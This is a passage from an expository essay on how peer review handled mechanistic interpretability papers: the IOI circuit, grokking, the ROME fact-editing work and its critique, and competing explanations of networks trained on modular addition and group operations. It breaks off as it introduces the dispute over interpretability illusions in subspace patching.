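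The same reviewer, replying to the authors' response, also questioned the choice of an average as the measure of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all sentences for the model, did the same for the circuit, and compared the two averages. One could instead compare model and circuit on each sentence and then average the sizes of the gaps. The two procedures can give very different results, as in this made-up example with four sentences:

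| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

By the first procedure the circuit is perfect, since both averages are 3.5. By the second it is off by 2 on a typical sentence, and on sentence 2 it prefers the wrong name. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the first procedure and add up in the second. In symbols, with $d_M$ and $d_C$ for the two logit differences on a sentence,

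$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[d_M]-\mathbb{E}[d_C]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,|d_M-d_C|\,\right]$$

and the two sides are equal only if the circuit never errs in both directions.

Chan confirms that the IOI circuit does not hold up well on the stricter measure, but he still thinks the paper used the right measure. If part of the variation between sentences is noise, a researcher who wants to know why the model does well has no reason to explain that part, and anyone required to match every fluctuation would have to explain even a network with random weights. He grants that the choice depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to understand the model's failures needs to know about sentence 2. "Interpretability in the Wild" itself reports that the logit difference varies a good deal between sentences (its standard deviation is about 40%) and that there is no good hypothesis for why. It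 suggests that the model may use slightly different circuits for different templates.

So the reviewer had found a real limit of the evidence, even if the authors had a defensible answer. Chan writes that the two critical comments impressed him and were one reason he came to think better of academic peer review. His praise is more credible because he had helped argue the authors' side. But this is one person's recollection of one unusually good reviewer, and another admirer of the paper guessed that trying to satisfy peer review had made it harder to read.

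Other weaknesses in the indirect object identification paper remained after review. Partly in response to the paper, Redwood later developed causal scrubbing, a stricter test that tries to remove more of the information that could help the model. Its results suggested that the circuit is missing something important. Chan points out that the authors could not have used a test that did not yet exist, although their own worst-case search had already turned up signs of a problem.

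He also worries about percentages like 87%, in this paper and others like it. Suppose guessing at random gives an error of 10, the full model 2.1 and the proposed explanation 2.6. The explanation then recovers 7.4 out of a possible 7.9, or about 94%. But a model a hundred times smaller may also have an error of 2.6, in which case the explanation leaves out whatever makes the larger model better, and a reviewer who sees only the percentage will not notice.

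Researchers have kept using the indirect object identification task, and it was central to a later dispute over what patching can prove. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda recommends the paper as an example of how to reverse engineer real models rigorously.

### The grokking paper before and after review

Grokking is a delayed form of learning. A small network trained on arithmetic first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Long after its performance on the training examples has stopped improving, it rather suddenly begins to get new ones right. Nanda investigated this in 2022 as an independent research project and wrote it up in a forum post, which already included the finding that the network adds numbers using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, in effect by rotating around a circle.

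The resulting five-author paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), centers on progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training while the network's visible performance seems to jump. Once the researchers knew the network's algorithm, they could go back and measure how much of it was in place at each point in training. They describe three phases in which the network memorizes, then gradually forms the circuit that generalizes, and finally removes the memorized solution. Nanda later added a note to the forum post calling the ICLR version significantly updated, without saying how much of the updating was due to reviewers.

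*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* also has two versions of its abstract. The OpenReview version describes measures that "precede the grokking phase transition" and concludes that it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks. The January 2023 preprint claims full reverse engineering only for the networks in the study, but it is more definite about grokking, which it says arises gradually "rather than being a sudden shift".

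In this case the reviewers could have had some influence, because the preprint came out two months after the reviews. But the authors also had those two months to think about their results, and nobody involved has publicly credited a reviewer with either change. Chan's recollections of a helpful critic are only about the IOI paper.

ICLR lists the paper by Nanda and colleagues in the top 25% of accepted papers, with an in-person oral presentation. *Venue Summary*, a compilation of conference statistics on the website Paper Copilot, counts 280 papers in this class out of 4,955 submissions, or 5.7%. Their average review scores ranged from 5.5 to 8.8, with a mean of 7.16, compared with a mean of 6.37 for papers accepted only as posters.

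ICLR asked authors to choose the closest subject area, and OpenReview lists this paper on modular addition under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", which covered AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability, human-AI interaction and ethics. Its reviewers may therefore have worked on fairness or privacy, and could easily have had no experience of reverse-engineering a network. The authors also had to certify that their submission contained no web address that could identify them, although Nanda's post had already made the main result public under his own name.

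*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea of a progress measure to a 2022 paper by Barak and colleagues on another artificial task. Nanda and colleagues' contribution was to derive such measures from an understanding of the network's algorithm, and this has held up fairly well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated the technique most completely, but notes that they typically analyze the finished network first and then apply the measure to earlier stages. This limits Nanda and colleagues' broader aim of understanding how new abilities emerge in larger models, because a measure that requires the finished mechanism can explain a jump in ability afterwards but can't predict one.

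### Were these the first?

Chan calls the two papers the joint first mechanistic interpretability work at a top conference. Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt this in their own introduction, which cites two papers published before ICLR 2023 as examples of mechanistic interpretability. Geiger and colleagues' paper on causal abstraction appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, and Meng and colleagues' paper on locating and editing facts in language models appeared there in 2022. Geiger and colleagues swapped internal values between runs to test whether a network computes the same intermediate steps as a simple causal model. The IOI team did something similar a year later.

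The answer depends on what "mechanistic" means. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim about how the model works, and both NeurIPS papers make one. A broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals, which would include even older work. Chan's claim is plausible only under their narrow cultural definition, in which the term refers to a particular movement of researchers. He seems to have meant something like this, since he qualifies a nearby remark about the field with "at least in this community".

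The IOI paper can more safely be called one of the first to trace the whole circuit for a task. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a page of course material, explains that earlier researchers had mostly studied individual parts of a model, and that in 2022 a couple of papers began to trace whole circuits. It lists the IOI paper as an example. Even Nanda calls the IOI circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

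Chan also believes that the two acceptances brought the field a good deal of legitimacy and academic interest. That could be true even if the priority claim is wrong, because academics who had never read the forum posts could now find the work at a conference they attended. But he gives no figures, and interest in language models was growing quickly in early 2023 for other reasons.

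## Locating and editing facts: a NeurIPS paper and its NeurIPS critique

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (NeurIPS 2022) identified where a language model seemed to store facts, then changed individual facts by editing the weights there. A critique, "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (NeurIPS 2023), found that knowing where a fact is stored is almost no help in editing it. Both papers passed main-track review.

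### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model in the indirect object study. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Instead of swapping in a different building, they blur the original one with random noise:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
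2. Run it again, but add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of the restored activation is

$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations just before the prediction also had strong effects, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. The early site was a new finding, and most of its effect came from the blocks of ordinary neurons known as MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points,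 compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, its middle-layer MLPs look up what it has memorized about the subject, and attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, which mattered in the later dispute.

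### Rewriting it

To test this account, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix *W* of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is a vector that stands for the subject, averaged over several texts that end in "Space Needle". The value $v_*$ is a vector chosen by optimization so that the model will answer, say, "Paris", without changing its idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. ROME then replaces *W* with

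$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the memory now returns the new value for the Space Needle. The matrix *C* records how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other memories. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

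The edits worked well on CounterFact, a set of false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. In a demonstration on their project page, the team edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the model gave directions to Rome.

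### From location to edit and back

Meng and colleagues chose to edit the middle layers because of their tracing results, then used the edits as evidence for those results. They applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token, and found that edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers and generalized best to new wordings at layer 18. They took this to suggest that they had "an accurate understanding not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

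This evidence comes from averages over many facts, which show that tracing effects are largest and edits are most successful in the middle layers. Suppose tracing places the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 5 and the Space Needle's at layer 17. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work better at layer 5 for the Eiffel Tower and at layer 17 for the Space Needle. The averages can't show whether this is true, because tracing effects and edit success could both peak in the middle layers for unrelated reasons.

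### The same test, one fact at a time

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (NeurIPS 2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the missing comparison between tracing facts and editing them. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew, since a fact the model doesn't know can't be located in it. They traced each fact through the model's 28 layers, then edited it separately at nine of them. For many facts, tracing effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that editing methods normally change.

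The critique's main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that an edit achieves. If an edit raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the increase is 0.7 out of a possible 0.8, so the score is 0.875. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

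They then used regression to ask how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could account for:

| What the regression knows | Share of variation explained (ROME) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the regression knows which layer the editor changed, the tracing result adds 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failed edits to the last layer. Where nearly every edit succeeds, no measurement of individual facts can predict much. Hase and colleagues also report results that are less affected by this problem. When they scored edits on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success. Tracing could have explained much of the rest,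 but it added only 2.4 percentage points.

Knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful for other kinds of edit, such as erasing the fact, than for inserting a falsehood. The team therefore tried five editing tasks, each with four methods: ROME; MEMIT, a successor that here spreads the change over five layers; and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

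| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added, over the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

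Fact forcing has little practical use. Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, but even on this task, the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the causal tracing results did.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also considers whether facts might be spread across so many layers that an edit at any layer would change part of the fact. In 74 of the 652 cases, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. For these cases, taking the tracing effect into account raised the share of variance in ROME's editing success that could be explained from 92.7% to 92.9%.

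### What the critique refutes

Hase and colleagues refute the claim that tracing a fact shows which MLP layer to edit to change it, at least for these models and methods. If an edit at layer 6 can overwrite a fact that tracing locates at layer 17, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. They list twelve earlier studies that checked a proposed location by intervening there, so this problem extends well beyond ROME.

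The critique accepts that ROME works, that causal tracing has revealed the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token in factual recall, and that ROME does better on average when aimed at that token. It interprets tracing as showing where information travels during a run, not where an engineer should intervene.

They explain this by suggesting that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers. If that conjecture is right, there was little reason to expect an edit to work best where tracing located the fact, and the peak at layer 18 is weak evidence of where any particular fact is stored.

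The two papers cite the same 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, on reordering a language model's layers, for opposite conclusions. Meng and colleagues cite it to show that reordering layers does little harm, which supports the idea that layers are interchangeable. Hase and colleagues cite it to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which makes their own explanation surprising. The ROME project page describes the finding as being about *adjacent* layers, so both could be right, but neither paper's reviewers got this discrepancy resolved. A later paper on activation patching proposed a different explanation, in which edits switch on pathways that lie dormant in the unedited model.

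### What changed between preprint and publication

Hase and colleagues posted a preprint in January 2023. The conference version has the same main numbers but adds a second dataset, a second method of localization (setting activations to zero instead of restoring them), and the paragraph in which they question their own explanation. Reviewers often ask for checks like these. In the published paper, Hase and colleagues thank their reviewers for "useful comments" but don't describe the comments, so we can't tell from the paper whether reviewers prompted any of the additions.

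In both versions, the introduction overstates the finding by calling tracing results and edit success "statistically uncorrelated", when "practically unrelated" would have been accurate. The correlation of −0.13 is statistically significant, as are several of the tiny gains in the regressions.

A March 2022 preprint of the original paper was called *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, and the published title replaces "Knowledge" with the more modest "Associations". The paper's reviewers could reasonably have asked for the comparison that Hase and colleagues made later. It needed no new method, and the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, taking about twelve hours for the traces and eight for each editing method. But a reviewer would have had to notice that agreement between averages did not settle the question.

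### The original authors and later tests

Meng and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply. Meng and Bau had discussed the methods and conclusions with the critics before the preprint appeared, and both versions of the critique thank them for it. The ROME project page still presents the localization result without mentioning the critique. However, Kowshik and Feucht (2024) teach the critique alongside the original paper in *Factual Association*, course notes on the website of Bau's lab, and call it "a response to David's paper".

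Bau also co-authored *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies both techniques to a language model with a different architecture. The paper cites the critique as a reason to test edits at each layer instead of relying on the trace, and it finds, as Hase and colleagues had, that ROME works over a wide range of early and middle layers. It thus concedes the point in practice, but it neither defends nor retracts the 2022 argument.

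*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, an ICML 2024 workshop paper, addresses the reverse question of how much a successful edit reveals about location. It proposes judging a location by the best possible intervention there, so that the result doesn't depend on which edit a researcher happened to try.

Two papers from 2026 add to the case against choosing a layer by tracing alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Both figures compare layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the high one doesn't contradict the fact-by-fact result. Two other ways of locating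 facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, which suggests that tracing measures something real even where it is a poor guide to editing.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that the layer a trace identifies may depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the fact. Tracing the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts gave layers 16, 12 and 20, and two wordings for the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are a handful of examples from a software demonstration, not a systematic study. If they are typical, an editor who wants to change a fact under every wording has no single layer to target.

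### A spotlight for a critique

NeurIPS presented the original paper as an ordinary poster and the critique as a spotlight, a distinction it gives to a minority of accepted papers. A main track can therefore accept a paper whose main result disputes another paper from the same conference, and even rank it higher. This is some evidence that conferences don't reward only new methods.

However, this is only one case, and a favorable one. The criticized paper was well known, and its authors had released their code and data and were willing to talk to the critics. Besides offering a refutation, Hase and colleagues devised new editing tasks and challenged an assumption shared by a dozen other studies. A critique showing only that one of ROME's scores was too high would have mattered to far fewer readers. Rejected critiques are also hard to count because NeurIPS doesn't routinely publish reviews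 of papers it rejects.

The result was also surprising, a word that appears in the paper's title. If tracing had predicted edit success quite well on the same 652 facts, the experiment would have been just as careful and would have supported the 2022 claim much more strongly. But NeurIPS might not have accepted that paper, let alone given it a spotlight.

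## Networks that learn arithmetic: explanations corrected by later papers

The network in the grokking paper has only 12,769 possible inputs, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 112. Researchers can check an explanation of such a network against every input, and a later paper can show exactly which step is wrong. Disputes about a model the size of GPT-J tend to stay partly open because nobody can list everything it computes. Between 2023 and 2025, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each published a main-track paper that corrected an explanation of a network that learned arithmetic.

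### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, much as a clock does with 12. Nanda and colleagues found that their network places each number on a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network then works in four steps:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of the angles for *a* and *b*.
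2. It multiplies these and combines the products, which gives the sine and cosine of the summed angle. If the two angles are α and β, the cosine is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. For every candidate answer *c*, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

Take 4 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is worth 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 4 sits at 205.7 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The cosine of the sum is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (−0.43)(−0.97), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The scores at two frequencies are:

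| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone gives 2 the highest score, but adding the second wave widens its lead because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. The wider lead matters more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

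The main network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs, and its error on unseen sums fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced its outputs with this weighted sum. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The results were broadly the same with other moduli, numbers of layers and amounts of training data.

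### A second algorithm for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of attention instead. They trained two one-layer transformers (the architecture of language models) on addition modulo 59, one with standard attention and the other with attention fixed at a constant. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The standard one used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other couldn't use attention to multiply and used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

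The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center, though some lie on opposite sides of it. The network then uses absolute values to ignore the side, with the help of the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The scores for a candidate *c* are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

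The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. In the example modulo 7, the sums 1 + 1, 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all give 2. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all four sums, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, in that order. The Pizza's score is low when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so a network has to use other frequencies to get those sums right.

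Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from these formulas. Gradient symmetry compares the output's response to a small change in the first number's position with its response to a small change in the second's. The responses should match in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two positions, but not in the Clock, which multiplies the positions together. Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the right answer's score that remains among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, and it should be low for the Pizza.

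| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that, for single circles isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. Across many networks trained with attention partly turned down, the algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and the switch came at higher attention in wider networks.

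So the Clock still explains the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but it isn't how networks in general learn this task. ICLR's reviewers could have asked for a test on a network without attention, but the paper's results gave them no reason to. *The Clock and the Pizza* doesn't give a complete list of the algorithms networks learn either. Only 34% of its one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest for future study.

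NeurIPS accepted Zhong and colleagues' paper for an oral presentation in 2023. A later paper presented at NeurIPS, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, disputes its conclusion. The later paper finds Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers of both architectures, and argues that the two circuits are instances of one mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also claims a single algorithm, at a more abstract level. The two measurements still distinguish the networks, so the disagreement is largely about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms.

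### From sums to shuffles

Shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. The 120 possible shuffles, combined in this way, form a group called $S_5$. Addition modulo 113 is another group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. The paper appeared in ICML's 2023 proceedings. Chan and Nanda had also worked on the grokking paper.

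Their algorithm uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their product. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), which is largest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

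They offered four kinds of evidence from a network trained on $S_5$:

- Traces from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs.
- The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations.
- They could recover the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the hidden neurons.
- Deleting the larger ρ(*ab*) component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

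The weak point in Chughtai and colleagues' explanation was the multiplication. They worked out how neurons could perform it for only one representation, whose matrices are single numbers, 1 or −1. For the other representation, which uses four-by-four matrices, the paper shows that the product is present but not how the neurons compute it. The product, ρ(*ab*), accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons concerned. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that an unexplained 12.1% was a by-product of the multiplication.

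They also reported that all their networks used the algorithm, including networks without attention trained on addition modulo 113. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Pizza result, which became public four months after their preprint.

### The same networks, explained by cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup for five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. It found neurons that each test one fact about the result, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5.

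The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position *m*. The second shuffle moves the card in some position *n* to position 5. So the combined shuffle moves card 1 to position 5 exactly when *m* = *n*. To test this, the neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts the value of *n* from the value of *m*. If *m* and *n* are both 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If *m* is 2 and *n* is 4, it is 2 − (−2) = 4. A nonzero result rules out every answer that puts card 1 in position 5, and 25 such tests, one for each card and position, identify the shuffle.

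All the shuffles that move card 1 to position 2 form a coset, the set you get by combining every member of a smaller group (a subgroup) with one fixed element. Other neurons used cosets of other subgroups. In 228 networks, the inputs to more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of these neurons the variation within cosets was close to zero.

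Stander and colleagues then re-examined the earlier evidence and found no lookup table of matrices and no matrix multiplication, except for the representation that uses only 1 and −1. The rest of the evidence fitted cosets equally well because, in the four-dimensional representation, the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹) is the number of cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts correctly placed cards will therefore produce the outputs that the matrix algorithm predicts.

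They also made predictions that do not follow from the matrix algorithm. Neurons in these networks replace negative sums with zero, which loses information when all that matters is whether the sum is zero. Using the absolute value instead should therefore help, and it lowered the average loss from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹² without retraining. Reversing the sign of both inputs made no difference, as expected, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to 0%.

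The matrix multiplication in the middle of the algorithm was the claim that failed. A reviewer in 2023 could have noticed that the main text skipped this step, but the fit to the outputs and the deletions looked like strong confirmation, and both tests would have given much the same results under the rival explanation. A reviewer had to think of cosets to see the problem. Stander and colleagues write that, even with access to the networks, they needed "extensive effort" to work out why the two analyses diverged.

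ICML published *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* in its 2024 proceedings, a year after the paper it disputes. The abstract presents the disagreement as a lesson about how difficult interpretability research is. In the acknowledgments, the team thanks Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### A partial reconciliation, with proofs

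Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. They found that each neuron is built from a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For five cards, the set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Any neuron input built this way has both the representation structure that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the coset structure that Stander and colleagues saw.

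If *x* and *y* are the two shuffles, *z* is a candidate answer, *B* is the set of vectors and *a* is a fixed vector, one group of neurons computes the score

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[a^{\top}(b-b')\right]$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When *z* is correct, the matrix in the middle is the identity and each term contains the overlap between *b* and *b′*. The overlap is largest when the two vectors are the same, but then the ReLU factor is zero. The minus sign makes large terms count against a candidate, so the correct answer escapes the heaviest penalties.

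This account explains why the networks in the 2023 paper learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The first needs at least 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors. The second needs 10 vectors and so 100 neurons, and the main network had only 128.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn each one into a proof. The brute-force way to establish a network's accuracy is to run all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good explanation should allow a shortcut:

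1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network.
2. Calculate by how much the idealized network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count a pair as proved correct if the preference is larger than this limit.

| Method, over 100 networks trained on $S_5$ | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% |
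| Vector sets | 50.4% |
| Cosets | 0% |

The proofs from vector sets took about a third as long as brute force. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the others. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the new explanation. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of them, which is more modest than the "completely reverse engineer" in the coset paper's abstract.

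The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wu and colleagues translated the explanation into a proof themselves and concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Their stronger criticism is that passing the intervention tests is weak support for cosets. When they repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, the results went in the same direction. ICML's reviewers could have asked for such a control, but it would have required a network with a known, different mechanism. The gaps in the explanation were easier to see, since it left many of the output weights undetermined and omitted the bias terms (constants added to the outputs).

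Wu and colleagues published their paper at ICLR in 2025. They thank their anonymous reviewers for suggestions that improved its clarity, but they don't credit anyone in review with correcting the science.

### Corrections that came with a replacement

The proof technique first appeared at an ICML workshop and then at NeurIPS, both in 2024, according to the ML Anthology, an online bibliography. ICML 2025 included *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), in which Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues propose another new way to check explanations. They state axioms that a valid explanation should satisfy and apply them to the 2023 analysis of modular addition and to a new analysis of a network that solves logic problems.

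*The Discrete-Log Clock*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, corrects the view that networks use a messier method to multiply modulo a prime than to add. Earlier researchers had found that multiplication seemed to need every frequency, which the paper attributes to their using the Fourier transform suited to addition. Under the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns multiplication into addition by using logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

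Conferences do accept papers that contradict earlier ones on this subject, and the coset paper is the best evidence that they may do so on the merits. It devotes a section to the claims it could not replicate, and ICML accepted it even though it studied the same toy task on the same kind of network. But it also offered a new mechanism, while *The Clock and the Pizza* offered a new algorithm and two measurements, and Wu and colleagues offered a new explanation and proofs. None of these papers only reported that an earlier explanation was wrong and left the question open.

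This may have had scientific reasons. The output evidence for matrix multiplication looked convincing until someone described another mechanism that would produce the same evidence, so here the new explanation was a large part of the refutation. A report showing only that the neurons do not seem to multiply matrices would have been weaker, and readers might have attributed the result to a faulty replication. It would still have been useful in early 2023, well before the coset explanation was ready. No paper in this sequence was a report of that kind, so whether a main track would have accepted one is unknown.

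## The "interpretability illusion" dispute over patching subspaces

Patching a whole activation replaces every feature in it, so researchers who want to find a single feature patch only part of it, such as one direction in activation space. In 2023, three researchers published a paper arguing that such a patch can have the desired effect on the output without revealing anything about how the model works. The developers of the main method for finding these directions published a rebuttal in January 2024. One of them, Atticus Geiger, also co-authored the version of the 2023 paper that ICLR published in 2024.

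### From a layer to a direction

Take two prompts, A and B, and a direction *v* of length 1. The projection $p_A$ measures how far the activation on prompt A extends along *v*, and $p_B$ does the same for prompt B. Patching from A into B along *v* gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

The activation now matches A along *v* and is unchanged in every perpendicular direction. The same idea works for a subspace with several dimensions.

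Nobody can try every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Geiger and his colleagues at Stanford developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find good ones. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, the researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might be using. DAS then uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, to search for a part of the activation that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables when patched. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. DAS uses only the network's answers to evaluate patches, so it doesn't show by what route a patch produced them.

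### The right output by the wrong route

Georg Lange, Aleksandar Makelov and Neel Nanda first made their argument in a 2023 forum post, where they acknowledged that calling the effect an illusion was a judgment call. A NeurIPS workshop version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, followed. The fullest statement is a preprint with the same title (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023).

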